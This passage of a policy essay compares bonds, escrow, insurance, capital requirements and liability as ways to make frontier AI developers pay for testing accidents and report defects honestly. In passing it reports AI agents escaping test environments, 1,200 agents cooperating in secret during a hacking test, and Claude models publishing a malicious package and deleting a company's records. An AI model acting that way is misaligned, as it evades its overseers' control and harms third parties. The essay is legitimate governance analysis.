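Existing insurance would not fill much of the gap. Trout thinks developers' current policies probably cover most small accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad information, although more insurers are starting to exclude AI. But the policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap what the insurer pays for any single mistake. Under a $5 million cap, the insurer would pay only $5 million in total for a data breach that led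 to 50 lawsuits.

Trout's test uses $20 billion, which is a sensible figure for asking what insurance could add but shows little about whether developers have reason to account for all the harm they might do. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that the largest harms AI might cause far exceed the liquidation value of any AI company, meaning what its assets would fetch if it were broken up and sold. He writes that judgments above that value "deter nothing." This is a little too strong, since owners also lose the company's future, but there is still a limit to how much they can lose. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth $1.75 trillion could lose only about a ninth of that amount.

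Alphabet and probably Anthropic have enough to lose from an accident causing tens of billions of dollars in damage that requiring them to post a bond would not change their incentives. A new company with just over $500 million in revenue, the level at which the state laws' heavier duties begin, might be unable to pay for even $1 billion of damage, which those laws define as catastrophic. Financial assurance would increase care the most at companies like that, but they would also find it hardest to afford. No developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and no bond of a realistic size would change that.

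### Relying on liability law alone

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would make AI safer than new rules would. President Trump has also rejected new safeguards and, Eastland reported, says the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

Weil and Arnold (2025) make a good case for relying on liability in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They argue that it suits a technology whose dangers nobody can yet measure. A regulator has to know which precautions work before an accident happens, whereas a court decides afterwards, when the facts are known, and the penalty grows with the harm. Each developer, which knows its own models best, chooses its own precautions. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can also agree on liability more easily, because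 a developer whose models turn out to be harmless pays nothing.

All of these advantages depend on someone owing the money, but Eastland's legal experts think existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what agents do. Both the developer and the customer shape an agent's behavior, and it is unsettled whether the developer must secure its model against contributing to harm or whether the customer shares the blame for the instructions it gives. Congress or the courts could settle these questions. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the development of frontier models, as they already do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

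Strict liability would not solve the problem of a developer that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, money beyond the victim's actual loss, when a small accident came close to being a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still has the money.

Suppose that the failures that cause a $100 billion catastrophe also cause an average of 100 small accidents for each catastrophe. The developer with $10 billion would leave $90 billion of the catastrophe's damage unpaid, so a court could add $900 million in punitive damages for each small accident. On average, the developer would then pay the missing $90 billion before the catastrophe happened. The precaution would again be worth its cost to the developer, provided that it reduced small accidents in the same proportion as catastrophes.

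If there were only five small accidents for each catastrophe, a court would have to award $18 billion in damages for each accident, more than the developer has. Weil accepts this limit and says the method works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. A court would also have to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that never happened. I doubt two expert witnesses' estimates for the break-in at Hugging Face would be within a factor of ten of each other.

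Criminal law can also deter a company that cannot pay damages, because the threat of prison does not depend on what the company owns. Shavell includes it among the remedies for judgment-proof firms but warns that it is costly to use. If Trump's remark about the Justice Department refers to prosecuting executives, prosecution would reach people whom a damages claim against a bankrupt company would not.

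Financial assurance cannot replace liability either. Weil and Arnold point out that a company that doesn't expect to owe damages has no reason to buy insurance. Even if a state required it to, the premium would reflect the chance of a successful lawsuit rather than the chance of harm. A bond for test accidents has the same weakness, but a bond for honest testing does not, because a developer can forfeit it without owing anyone damages.

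## Bonds, escrow, capital requirements and insurance compared

Suppose a regulator tells a developer with $10 billion in assets and no debts to guarantee $1 billion for accidents during testing. The developer could do this in several ways. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets owners of underground fuel tanks use most of these. EPA's *Financial Responsibility* lists insurance, self-insurance, a guarantee, a surety bond, a letter of credit and a trust fund. A regulator could also require the developer to keep a minimum amount of capital.

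The choice matters most if the developer goes bankrupt. Suppose it later borrows $15 billion and loses it all on a failed product, so that it still has only $10 billion in assets when a test does $1 billion of damage. It owes $16 billion. If nobody has secured the $1 billion, the victims share the assets with the lenders. Everyone gets 62.5 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive $625 million.

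### Escrow and trust funds

Under an escrow arrangement, the developer deposits $1 billion of its own cash with a bank or another neutral party, which releases it only when stated conditions are met. A trust fund works similarly, but the trustee holds the money for the benefit of the victims or the regulator.

Either arrangement protects the money from the developer's other creditors. In the bankruptcy above, the victims get their full $1 billion and the lenders recover 60 cents on the dollar from the remaining $9 billion. The victims' extra $375 million comes from the lenders. The terms need careful drafting, because creditors can usually claim whatever interest a bankrupt firm still has in the account. If the developer could withdraw the cash at any time, its creditors could probably claim it.

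But escrow does not raise what the developer stands to lose. A developer with $10 billion still owns $10 billion after putting a tenth of it in escrow. In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident, the $100 million precaution that halves the risk would still save the developer only $50 million a year, so it would not be worth the price to the developer.

Escrow can make a penalty more certain, though smaller. If a developer skips a test it promised to run, the regulator can keep the cash without having to win a lawsuit and then try to collect. Escrow is therefore better suited to ensuring honest testing than to dealing with catastrophes.

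The neutral party has no reason to check anything except whether someone has met the conditions for releasing the money. The main cost is the return the developer gives up by leaving the money in escrow. If the cash earns 4% in government bonds and the developer could have earned 15% by investing it, a $1 billion escrow costs the developer $110 million a year. Tax can add to this. *Environmental Financial Responsibility*, an archived summary from the US Small Business Administration, explains that tax law treated such funds as if the firm still controlled them.

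### Surety bonds and letters of credit

A surety promises to pay the regulator up to $1 billion if the developer fails in its duty, and then recovers the money from the developer. As long as the developer is solvent, it bears the whole loss, just as it would without a bond. In the bankruptcy above, the surety would pay $1 billion, claim repayment alongside the lenders, recover $625 million and lose $375 million.

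That possible loss gives the surety a reason to watch the developer. It will examine the developer's accounts before issuing the bond and can refuse to renew it, which would warn the regulator of trouble. However, a surety cares much more about whether the developer can repay it than about how well the developer tests its models, so a careless developer with plenty of money is a good customer. A surety can also demand collateral, and if it asked for the full $1 billion in cash, it would have almost no reason to watch the developer, who would pay about as much as for escrow.

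A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the regulator when the regulator presents certain documents. The bank then collects the money from the developer, as it would a loan. The bank normally checks only the paperwork, whereas a surety can investigate and dispute whether the developer broke its duty. A letter of credit therefore pays out faster and suits duties whose breach is obvious, such as meeting a reporting deadline. A regulator that could draw on it after a disputed accident would have a lot of power over the developer.

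Both are usually cheaper than escrow because the developer keeps its cash. At an illustrative fee of 1% to 2% a year, a $1 billion guarantee would cost $10 million to $20 million a year. An unprofitable startup would probably pay more or have to post collateral, and a letter of credit would also reduce how much its bank would lend it.

### Capital requirements

Under a capital requirement, the developer's owners must keep a certain amount of their own money in the business, measured as assets less debts, but they don't have to set any of it aside. The developer in the example starts with $10 billion of capital, so a $1 billion requirement would change nothing on the day it took effect.

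The requirement would later limit how much the developer could borrow. A developer with $10 billion in assets could owe no more than $9 billion, so after a $1 billion accident it could still pay its lenders and victims in full. This works only if the regulator notices that the developer's net assets are falling in time to act. If the debts had already reached $15 billion, the victims would get the same $625 million as they would without the rule.

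A higher requirement could also make the developer take more care, but only if the new money came from its owners. Suppose the minimum were $12 billion. The developer would have to raise the extra $2 billion by selling new shares or keeping profits it would otherwise have paid out, because borrowing would increase its debts as much as its assets. It would then have $12 billion to lose, and the $100 million precaution would save it $60 million a year instead of $50 million. The minimum would have to reach $20 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

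### Liability insurance

With insurance, the developer pays a premium every year, and if an accident happens, the insurer pays the victims and generally has no right to recover the money from the developer. In the bankruptcy above, the victims would get $1 billion from the insurer and the lenders would divide the full $10 billion. But the insurer can refuse to pay if the policy excludes that type of accident or the developer lied on its application.

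Insurance gives a developer less reason to avoid accidents, because the insurer bears the loss. For example, a precaution that costs $3 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion test accident from 1% to 0.5% would reduce expected losses by $5 million a year. An uninsured developer with $10 billion would buy it, but a fully insured developer whose premium stayed the same either way would not, because it would save nothing.

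The insurer could encourage developers to take the precaution by reducing the premium by $5 million for those that do. Alternatively, it could make the developer pay the first $700 million of any loss, which would make the precaution worth $3.5 million a year to the developer. The discount works only if the insurer can check that the developer has taken the precaution. The large deductible doesn't require this check, but it reduces how much the insurer covers.

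Insurance is more useful when the harm is far larger than the developer's assets. Suppose the $10 billion developer also had to carry $10 billion of cover for the $100 billion accident. At a 1% annual risk, the cover would cost at least $100 million a year. If the insurer halved the premium for developers that took the $100 million precaution, the precaution would save the developer $50 million in premiums and $50 million in its own expected losses, so the developer would break even. It would also break even with $20 billion of capital, but its owners would have to put another $10 billion into the company.

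No developer could buy $1 billion of cover today. After talking with insurers, Trout concluded that a few might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Most ordinary cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail at amounts much above $500 million. At his rates, $1 billion of cover would cost $60 million to $100 million a year if insurers offered it.

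Insurance is also poorly suited to ensuring honest testing. Insurers don't generally cover deliberate wrongdoing, so a developer could not insure itself against the penalty for faking a test report. A surety usually has to pay the regulator even when its customer lied, and then seeks repayment from the customer.

### Guarantees, self-insurance and captive insurers

If the developer belongs to a larger company, the parent can promise to pay victims if the developer can't. This keeps a rich company from avoiding payment simply by moving dangerous tests into a subsidiary with no assets. But the promise doesn't help victims if the same disaster bankrupts both companies, and it gives no outsider a reason to monitor the developer.

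Under self-insurance, the regulator accepts the developer's own financial strength as proof that it can pay. Some coal-mining states have allowed the equivalent, called self-bonding. Self-insurance costs the developer almost nothing, but it leaves the regulator no fund to draw on. In the bankruptcy above, victims would get $625 million unless the regulator had demanded a better guarantee as the developer's finances worsened.

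AI companies might struggle to qualify under a strict financial test. For fuel tanks, EPA counts tangible net worth, which excludes goodwill and patent rights. Investors could value a startup at tens of billions of dollars, mostly for its models, staff and reputation, while it has few assets that a regulator would count.

A captive insurer is a more formal version of self-insurance. The developer sets up an insurance company that it owns and pays it premiums for a policy. The captive must meet an insurance regulator's solvency rules, so its reserves are somewhat safer than money in the parent's own accounts. But both the premiums and any losses stay within the corporate group unless the captive buys its own insurance from an outside insurer.

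Trout argues that the law should not let developers satisfy an insurance requirement with a captive insurer, because a captive won't act independently of its owner. It will probably charge whatever the parent wants, and since it doesn't sell to anyone else, it has less need for a good credit rating. He also worries about competition. If Google and Microsoft insured themselves, only smaller developers would need outside cover, and insurers might find that market too small to serve.

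A ban could leave developers with nowhere to buy the cover. Trout therefore proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as he did in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to object when another is careless. A captive has only one owner, so it lacks this pressure. A mutual might work less well in an industry with a handful of rivals that guard their research closely, because each would have to open its research to inspectors the others helped choose.

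| Instrument | Who bears a $1 billion loss | Who watches the developer | What victims get in the example bankruptcy | Rough yearly cost of securing $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow or trust fund | The developer | Nobody, beyond checking the release conditions | $1 billion | $110 million in lost returns |
| Surety bond | The developer, or the surety if the developer can't repay | The surety, mainly for signs of insolvency | $1 billion | $10 million to $20 million at 1% to 2% |
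| Letter of credit | The developer, or the bank if the developer can't repay | The bank, mainly for signs of insolvency | $1 billion | $10 million to $20 million at 1% to 2%, plus lost borrowing capacity |
| Capital requirement | The developer's owners | The regulator | $625 million, or the full sum if the regulator had kept debts down | Nothing if the owners' funds already exceed the minimum |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, above any deductible | The insurer | $1 billion, unless an exclusion applies | $60 million to $100 million at Trout's rates |
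| Parent guarantee | The parent | Nobody outside the group | $1 billion if the parent survives | Very little |
| Self-insurance | The developer | The regulator, by checking the accounts | $625 million | Very little |
| Captive insurer | The developer's own group | The regulator, for the captive's solvency | Whatever the captive has in reserve, up to $1 billion | Its running costs and the return on its reserves |

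### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance?

Economists have compared asset requirements and insurance in some detail. Much of their disagreement depends on whether an insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one.

Shavell assumes in his 2005 paper that each party's assets are fixed, so an asset requirement works only by excluding those who own too little. Those who qualify take as much care as before. When insurers can observe care, compulsory insurance raises it, and Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement then does better than the best asset requirement.

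When insurers can't observe care, either capital requirements or compulsory insurance may be better. Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care through the usual moral hazard and, to a lesser extent, because paying the premium leaves the party with less to lose. In Shavell's example, someone with $200,000 who might cause $1 million of harm pays $30,000 for partial cover. An accident would bankrupt that person with or without insurance, but with insurance they would lose $170,000 instead of $200,000.

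Shavell uses an example to show that asset requirements can do better than insurance. If its units are millions of dollars, an accident does $100 million of harm, and $2.49 million of care cuts its chance from 15% to 10%. A firm with $50 million at stake takes care because doing so cuts its expected loss by $2.5 million. If a requirement makes it pay even $300,000 for insurance, it has $49.7 million at stake, and care cuts its expected loss by slightly less than $2.49 million, so it stops taking care. Shavell chose numbers that make the firm's decision very close, so the example proves that insurance can do worse but not that it often will. For the $10 billion developer, even a $100 million premium would lower the value of the big precaution by only 1%.

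Shavell assumes that assets are fixed, so his model may understate how well capital requirements would work for a company. He notes that in a 1995 model by the economist Rohan Pitchford, owners respond to an asset requirement by putting more money into the firm, which then takes more care. A company valued in the tens of billions could add assets more easily than the drivers and small operators whom Shavell's model fits best.

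Equity capital might also help a developer that is short of cash, because it stays in the business, whereas insurance premiums use up cash every year. Firms short of cash take less care in Evans and Gilpatric's model. But a large amount of equity would also reduce the fear of ruin that can make other firms in the model extra careful. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the developer is profitable.

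The best requirements also depend on whether precautions make accidents less likely or less harmful. In Shavell's model, firms can only make accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed the model so that care reduces the size of the harm, and they found a stronger case for insurance and for stricter requirements. In their model, it could even be best to ban everyone who couldn't pay for the harm. Frontier testing involves both kinds of care. Isolating a test from the internet makes a break-in less likely, and monitoring that catches escaped agents within an hour limits the damage.

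Trout opposes letting developers meet a financial assurance mandate with assets alone. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI and would gain from compulsory insurance, though his argument doesn't depend on that. He thinks developers neglect catastrophic risks mostly because they are racing each other, their founders are overconfident, and safety research also benefits competitors who didn't pay for it. Requiring a minimum level of assets would change none of this, and Alphabet and Microsoft would already meet any plausible minimum.

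Trout thinks an outside insurer could do more. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. For AI, Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an insurer with a strong credit rating. If developers failed to form a mutual insurer, the government would make insurers pool the risk.

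Most of what Trout wants comes from having a competent outsider with power over the developer. An insurer with billions at stake has a strong motive to do that job well, but it isn't clear that insurers know how. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so records of past claims quickly go out of date. They propose basing premiums on evaluation results instead. But the developer has a motive to make those results look good, and testers still lack common standards for several of the most serious dangers.

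Trout accepts that insurers may fail to price each developer's precautions accurately, but says they can refuse cover to developers that lack particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do with customers who don't use multi-factor authentication. He says they can also charge by the scale of a company's operations. Charging by scale would discourage risky activity in general, but if testing counted as activity, a developer could lower its premium by testing less.

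He also acknowledges that liability insurers can save money by helping a customer avoid blame, for example by keeping damaging facts out of the record. A regulator that relied on insurers to make testing safer would need a separate penalty for hiding test results.

### The case for treating developers like banks

The best argument for capital requirements comes from banking. Bank supervisors don't approve every loan, but they require the owners to keep more of their own money in the bank when its assets are riskier, and they examine the bank regularly. If that money runs too low, they can restrict the bank's business before it becomes insolvent. The owners lose their money first, so they have a reason to control risks that the supervisor doesn't understand. Boyd, in *Banking on "Green Money"*, similarly compares environmental financial responsibility rules to minimum reserve requirements.

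*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) comes closest to an argument for capital requirements in AI. It argues that frontier rules should cover the company as a whole, as American law does in financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Rules based on training compute can miss dangerous models, it points out, because newer training methods produce more capable models with less computing. The paper doesn't propose a capital requirement and leaves open which duties a company should have. But a capital requirement fits its approach well, because a company has a balance sheet regardless of which model it builds next.

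Under a capital requirement, a supervisor could raise the minimum when a developer began running thousands of hacking agents with reduced safeguards, and lower it when the developer showed that it had fixed its monitoring. The supervisor could stop a developer that fell short from starting another large test until the owners put in more money. Nobody would have to prove negligence or argue over whether a trigger had occurred.

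According to Shavell, governments impose capital rules on banks because depositors usually can't tell how risky a bank is, and because government deposit insurance often costs a risky bank no more than a safe one. Banks can therefore take risks without paying for them. An AI developer that can't cover the harm it might do is in the same position. The case for capital rules is in one respect stronger for AI developers, because the people they might hurt, unlike depositors, never chose to deal with them.

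A bank supervisor can often spot problems early, because loans go bad over months and supervisors have long records of defaults. An AI developer could have all its capital intact the day before a disastrous accident. An AI supervisor would also have to guess how much capital each type of test required, with very little experience to go on. A requirement set too low would do nothing, and one set too high might lead developers to avoid the tests that people most need them to run.

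Even in banking, the value of higher capital requirements is disputed. Hendrickson (2014) accepts that banks with more capital are less likely to become insolvent but argues that reformers have mistaken the means for the end. A similar criticism applies to AI developers, since a very rich developer can still be careless, and a capital requirement would mainly ensure that it could pay for harm afterwards.

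### Small developers and new entrants

Capital requirements may reduce failures partly by reducing the number of small firms. In *Solvency regulation in the property-liability insurance industry*, Munch and Smallwood found that minimum capital requirements for insurers appeared to work this way. They interpret such requirements as a tax that falls more heavily on small, new firms.

Any fixed sum would have a similar effect on AI developers. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would have to put two years of revenue into a $1 billion escrow account. Buying $1 billion of insurance at Trout's rates would take 12% to 20% of its revenue, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The smaller company also has a weaker credit record, so a surety would probably ask it for collateral.

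The rule may still be fair, because a company that can't afford to insure a dangerous activity may be one that shouldn't carry it out. But Shavell's work suggests that an asset requirement can be a crude way to identify such companies. In another of his examples, an activity has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. A third of firms would gain $15 million from the activity and should go ahead, while the rest would gain only $5 million and should not.

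An asset requirement has to reach $50 million to deter firms with poor projects, since a firm with less than that expects to lose under $5 million. But it also shuts out every firm with a good project and less than $50 million. Compulsory insurance for the full harm costs $10 million, which deters the firms with poor projects and admits any firm with a good one that can raise the premium. Shavell adds that a company may be able to borrow the premium against its expected profits. This is harder for an AI startup, whose investors don't know whether there will be any profits.

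A mandate might also lower the price of insurance. Voluntary insurance tends to attract the customers most likely to have accidents, so insurers charge more. Trout's 2024 paper argues that a mandate would prevent this and spread the cost more widely. Changing bankruptcy law could also reduce costs. The Small Business Administration summary suggests that giving victims and regulators high priority in bankruptcy could let small firms meet their obligations through ordinary accounts, without paying a trustee or guarantor.

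The most common response to the burden on small developers is to require less financial assurance from them. EPA varies the amount it requires for underground storage tanks with the type and size of the business that owns them. Trout suggests that if a mandate applied to smaller AI developers, the required cover could rise with their level of activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead exempt small companies by regulating only developers whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. They count five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

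It would make more sense to base the requirement on the amount of testing than on revenue, because a startup with almost no sales could run a very dangerous test and would be the developer least able to pay for an accident. For example, a regulator could require $100,000 for each agent that a developer ran on hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. A startup running 20 agents would have to secure $2 million, which it could probably afford. The 1,200 agents that METR counted in OpenAI's July test would have required $120 million.

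Harm doesn't rise in proportion to the number of agents. A single Claude model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, and one agent with a dangerous enough ability could do more damage than a thousand weak ones. A regulator might therefore set a minimum amount of assurance that covers the cleanup after one harmful agent, and add a smaller amount for each additional agent.

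## When the money is lost, and who decides

After a regulator sets the amount, it has to specify which event will cause the developer to lose the money. This choice affects both how fast victims are compensated and how the developer behaves. The developer will try to avoid losing the money, and sometimes the cheapest way to do that is to stop looking for the event.

### Possible triggers

Forfeiture after a failed test would be quick, since results arrive within days, but it would often be wrong because testers can disagree widely. The developer also controls much of what determines the result. A model fails a hacking test if it hacks too well, so a developer can get it to pass by giving it less time, fewer tools or fewer attempts.

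An unreported test result takes longer to come to light, and finding it may take months or a whistleblower. Once someone finds it, there is little to argue about, unless the developer kept poor records or can claim that the run was only a trial. Requiring developers to register each test before running it would remove most of those excuses.

Release without testing is the easiest breach to check, because the launch date is public and the regulator knows whether it has received a report. Disputes would mostly concern what counts as a release. A developer might call a launch a preview, describe a new model as an update to an old one, or use a model internally for months. It might also run only a superficial test, so the rule would have to list the tests it requires.

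An escape from the test environment may be discovered within days, as at Hugging Face, or after seven months, as with Anthropic's January accident. Logs usually record what the agents did, but the definition of an escape leaves room for evasion. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so the one that tried to get harmful code into a public project had not escaped. If an escape cost developers money, they would have a reason to define the test environment broadly so that fewer incidents counted as escapes.

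A court judgment is the most careful way to establish who caused a loss and how large it was, but it can take years. A developer can also avoid a judgment by settling, often on terms that keep the facts private.

A measured event is a number that an outsider can check, such as how many computers outside the test ran an agent's code. Catastrophe bonds, which insurers sell to investors to cover natural disasters, often work this way. For example, the investors lose their money if a hurricane reaches a stated strength, and nobody has to prove fault or add up the damage first. But the number may match the harm poorly. A bond that paid once agents had run code on ten outside computers would have covered the malicious package that a Claude model published, which ran on 15, but would have paid nothing to the company whose records another Claude model deleted.

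| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test | Days | Low, since testers disagree | Run a weaker test |
| Unreported result | Months or longer | High once someone finds the record | Keep poor records, or call the run a trial |
| Release without testing | Days | High | Call the launch a preview or an update, or run a token test |
| Escape from the test environment | Days to months | Fairly high if the logs survive | Define the environment loosely, or don't look |
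| Court judgment | Years | Highest | Settle first |
| Measured event | Days | High for the number, lower for the harm | Little room if an outsider does the measuring |

For test accidents, a regulator could combine two of these. The bond could pay a modest fixed sum as soon as an outsider confirmed a measured event, and the rest after a court or arbitrator had worked out the loss.

### What it costs to report a defect

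Suppose a developer has posted a $100 million bond, which it forfeits if a test reveals a serious defect, and its engineers find one. If the company reports the defect, it loses $100 million for certain. If it hides the defect, and investigators uncover one hidden defect in five, it loses $20 million on average. For honesty to be cheaper, the developer must face an extra penalty, P, large enough that

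0.2 × ($100 million + P) > $100 million

P therefore has to exceed $400 million. The required penalty grows quickly as detection gets worse.

| Chance that investigators uncover a hidden defect | Extra penalty needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | More than $100 million |
| 1 in 5 | More than $400 million |
| 1 in 10 | More than $900 million |
| 1 in 20 | More than $1.9 billion |

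California's maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference. A larger penalty would not deter every company either, because a developer with $200 million in assets besides the bond cannot pay a further $400 million.

The same bond discourages a developer from looking for defects. If the company thinks an optional test has a 30% chance of revealing one, running the test costs it an average of $30 million in forfeited money, on top of the cost of the test itself. It can legally avoid that loss by not running the test.

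The regulator should therefore take the bond when a developer conceals a bad result or releases a model without the required tests, but not when the developer reports a bad result. A reported bad result should still have consequences, such as stronger safeguards and another round of testing, but these should address the danger rather than punish the developer for reporting it.

Reporting a defect could still cost a company money, because it can delay a launch. At $5 million a week, the earlier estimate for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a ten-week delay costs $50 million. Suppose the regulator also takes the model off the market for ten weeks whenever it uncovers a concealed defect. If it uncovers one in five, the penalty for concealment must still exceed $200 million to make reporting the less costly choice. A $100 million bond would be enough only if investigators uncovered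 more than one concealed defect in three. The regulator could reduce the penalty needed by shortening the delay after a report, for instance by promising to review a fix within two weeks.

### Money held until testing ends

Escrow also costs the developer more the longer testing lasts, which gives it a reason to test quickly. Suppose a developer deposits $1 billion when testing starts and gets it back when testing ends, and the account earns six percentage points a year less than the company could earn elsewhere. Six months of testing then costs $30 million in lost returns, and finishing in two months would save $20 million of that.

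Each extra week costs about $1.2 million. For the company with $500 million in revenue, that would increase the pressure to launch a week sooner by roughly a quarter, but a company 40 times as large would hardly notice.

The simplest solution is to hold the money for a fixed period. If the regulator keeps it for a year however long the tests take, the developer pays $60 million either way and saves nothing by finishing early. But a developer that can finish its tests in three months without rushing still pays for the full year. The refund should still depend on a full search of the test records, because otherwise a developer would gain by putting off the search until it had its money back.

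A regulator could instead require one standing bond for everything a company tests during the year. Weil suggests insurance policies that similarly cover the developer rather than particular models. The cost would then not depend on when any single test ended. A surety bond would also reduce the problem, because at a fee of 1% to 2% a year, an extra week costs $200,000 to $400,000.

### Bonds that shrink as evidence comes in

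Environmental economists have suggested letting the sum change. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes that a firm post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do, on top of a charge for damage already known. The money would be held in escrow, and the firm would get it back, with part of the interest, only by proving that the damage had not happened or would not happen. Otherwise the bond would pay for repairs and compensation. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) describes refunding the bond in portions as the firm shows that the worst case is less bad than feared.

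This reverses the burden of proof that injured people carry under ordinary liability, so the public no longer pays for uncertainty about a new technology.

Setting the sum is difficult when nobody has done the activity before. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, splits the activity into parts. For the parts with a track record, the regulator uses the expected loss. The other parts have no known probabilities, so the regulator asks how surprised informed people would be by each bad outcome and bases the sum on the worst one they would still find believable. In a hacking test, the regulator could use the expected loss for replacing stolen credentials, but would need the second method for a thousand cooperating agents loose in a hospital network. A single accident can change what people find believable, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power,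 so the break-in at Hugging Face would presumably have raised every developer's bond.

The attraction is that developers can save money by doing research. At a net cost of 6%, a $1 billion bond costs $60 million a year. If a $20 million study persuades the regulator that the worst believable loss is $400 million, the developer saves $36 million a year. Perrings adds that a firm may prefer to study a danger first and launch later, when the bond is smaller.

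Neither effect applies neatly to AI. A chemical company can often study a new compound safely in a laboratory before selling it, but a hacking test with the safeguards off is itself a hazard. A developer also gains only from research that it expects to lower the bond, so it would rather pay for studies showing that its safeguards work than for a search for new dangers, which might raise the bond. The regulator could start with a very high figure so that new findings would be less likely to raise it. But the list of possible outcomes is never complete, as Perrings acknowledges, and before July few people would have listed 1,200 agents cooperating in secret.

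Some of the evidence that such bonds work comes from a computer game. In *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994), volunteers ran a simulated firm for 60 imaginary years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. Between years 20 and 40, the rules changed from paying for damage afterwards to posting a bond in advance. Preliminary results showed more profit per unit of waste under the bond. But the bond always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The players also had no way to hide damage, which is the main thing a testing bond has to prevent.

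In *A decision model for financial assurance instruments in the upstream petroleum sector*, Ferreira, Suslick and colleagues (2004) think bonds best suit duties with a definite end and a cost that someone can estimate, such as plugging an oil well. They write that bonds may also suit accidents if the probabilities are known and the damage is neither catastrophic nor irreversible. They also observe that regulators are rarely open to unproven technology. If that held for AI, a developer might get no reduction in its bond for using a new containment method, and the bond would then give developers no incentive to invent one.

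### Three objections from labor economics

The most systematic criticism draws on research about bonds that workers forfeit if they shirk. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, working paper, 1991; revised version in *Ecological Economics*, 1993) identifies moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions as the three limits. All three apply to AI testing.

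A bond does not eliminate moral hazard, because a firm loses it only for damage that somebody detects and traces. A developer that expects its mistakes to go unnoticed still leaves others to bear the loss. An employer who may keep a shirking worker's bond has a reason to allege shirking, and an agency that kept forfeited money for its own budget would have a similar reason to find violations. Paying the money to victims or the Treasury would remove that incentive.

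An honest worker or a careful startup may face a liquidity constraint, meaning they don't have the cash to post a bond. Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favor large businesses and call this "exactly the desired effect," since a business that can't bear the cost of its risks shouldn't pass them to the public. Small firms could form associations to share the burden, or choose safer work. They also say the cost of tying up money would be minimal on average because the account earns interest. That may be true for an established manufacturer, but it is hard to believe for an AI startup that needs all its cash for computing.

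The US Constitution's ban on excessive fines may also limit how much a regulator can take. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man who had failed to report that he was taking it out of the country, because the sum was grossly out of proportion to the offense. A developer that lost $400 million for hiding a defect that never hurt anyone would surely cite that case. The developer might not win, since hiding a dangerous defect is more serious than failing to declare lawful cash, but the regulator would have to show why the concealment was dangerous.

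Shogren and colleagues also consider other workplace incentives, including efficiency wages, which are set above the going rate so that workers fear losing their jobs. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a faster review of each new model, which a developer would lose if it hid a test result. This penalty could apply even to a startup with no spare cash.

### The regulator as judge

Someone has to decide whether the developer broke its duty. Costanza and Cornwell wanted a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes over refunds, using the latest independent science and leaving the burden of proof on the firm. They suspected that a new independent agency would run the bonds better than the existing regulator.

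A government agency doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can demand documents. But it may lack the expertise to judge close cases, and it is open to political pressure. According to ARI, the Trump administration already holds back models based on criteria it has not specified. If an agency could take $100 million on the same basis, developers would have good reason to worry about losing the money for offending officials.

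Even without expertise in testing, a regulator could rule well on some forfeiture triggers, such as whether a developer released a model without filing a report. Deciding whether the report left out something important takes people who understand the tests.

### Verifiers that the developer pays

Much of the interest in 2026 has been in licensed private judges, known as independent verification organizations. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets," in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Ball proposed a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

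As Weil summarizes the case for private verifiers, legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and rules fixed in advance can't keep up. Verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to develop better tests. A verifier could also rule on a disputed test within weeks, while a court might take years.

The FRONTIER Act relies on such verifiers. Connecticut passed a law in the spring that lets a state agency approve up to five of them in a pilot program. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded certified developers from liability.

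Weil published the main criticism in July 2026. Under these plans, the developer usually chooses and pays its verifier, so a verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop for the most lenient one. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. Supporters answer that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's license. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments would have much less need of them.

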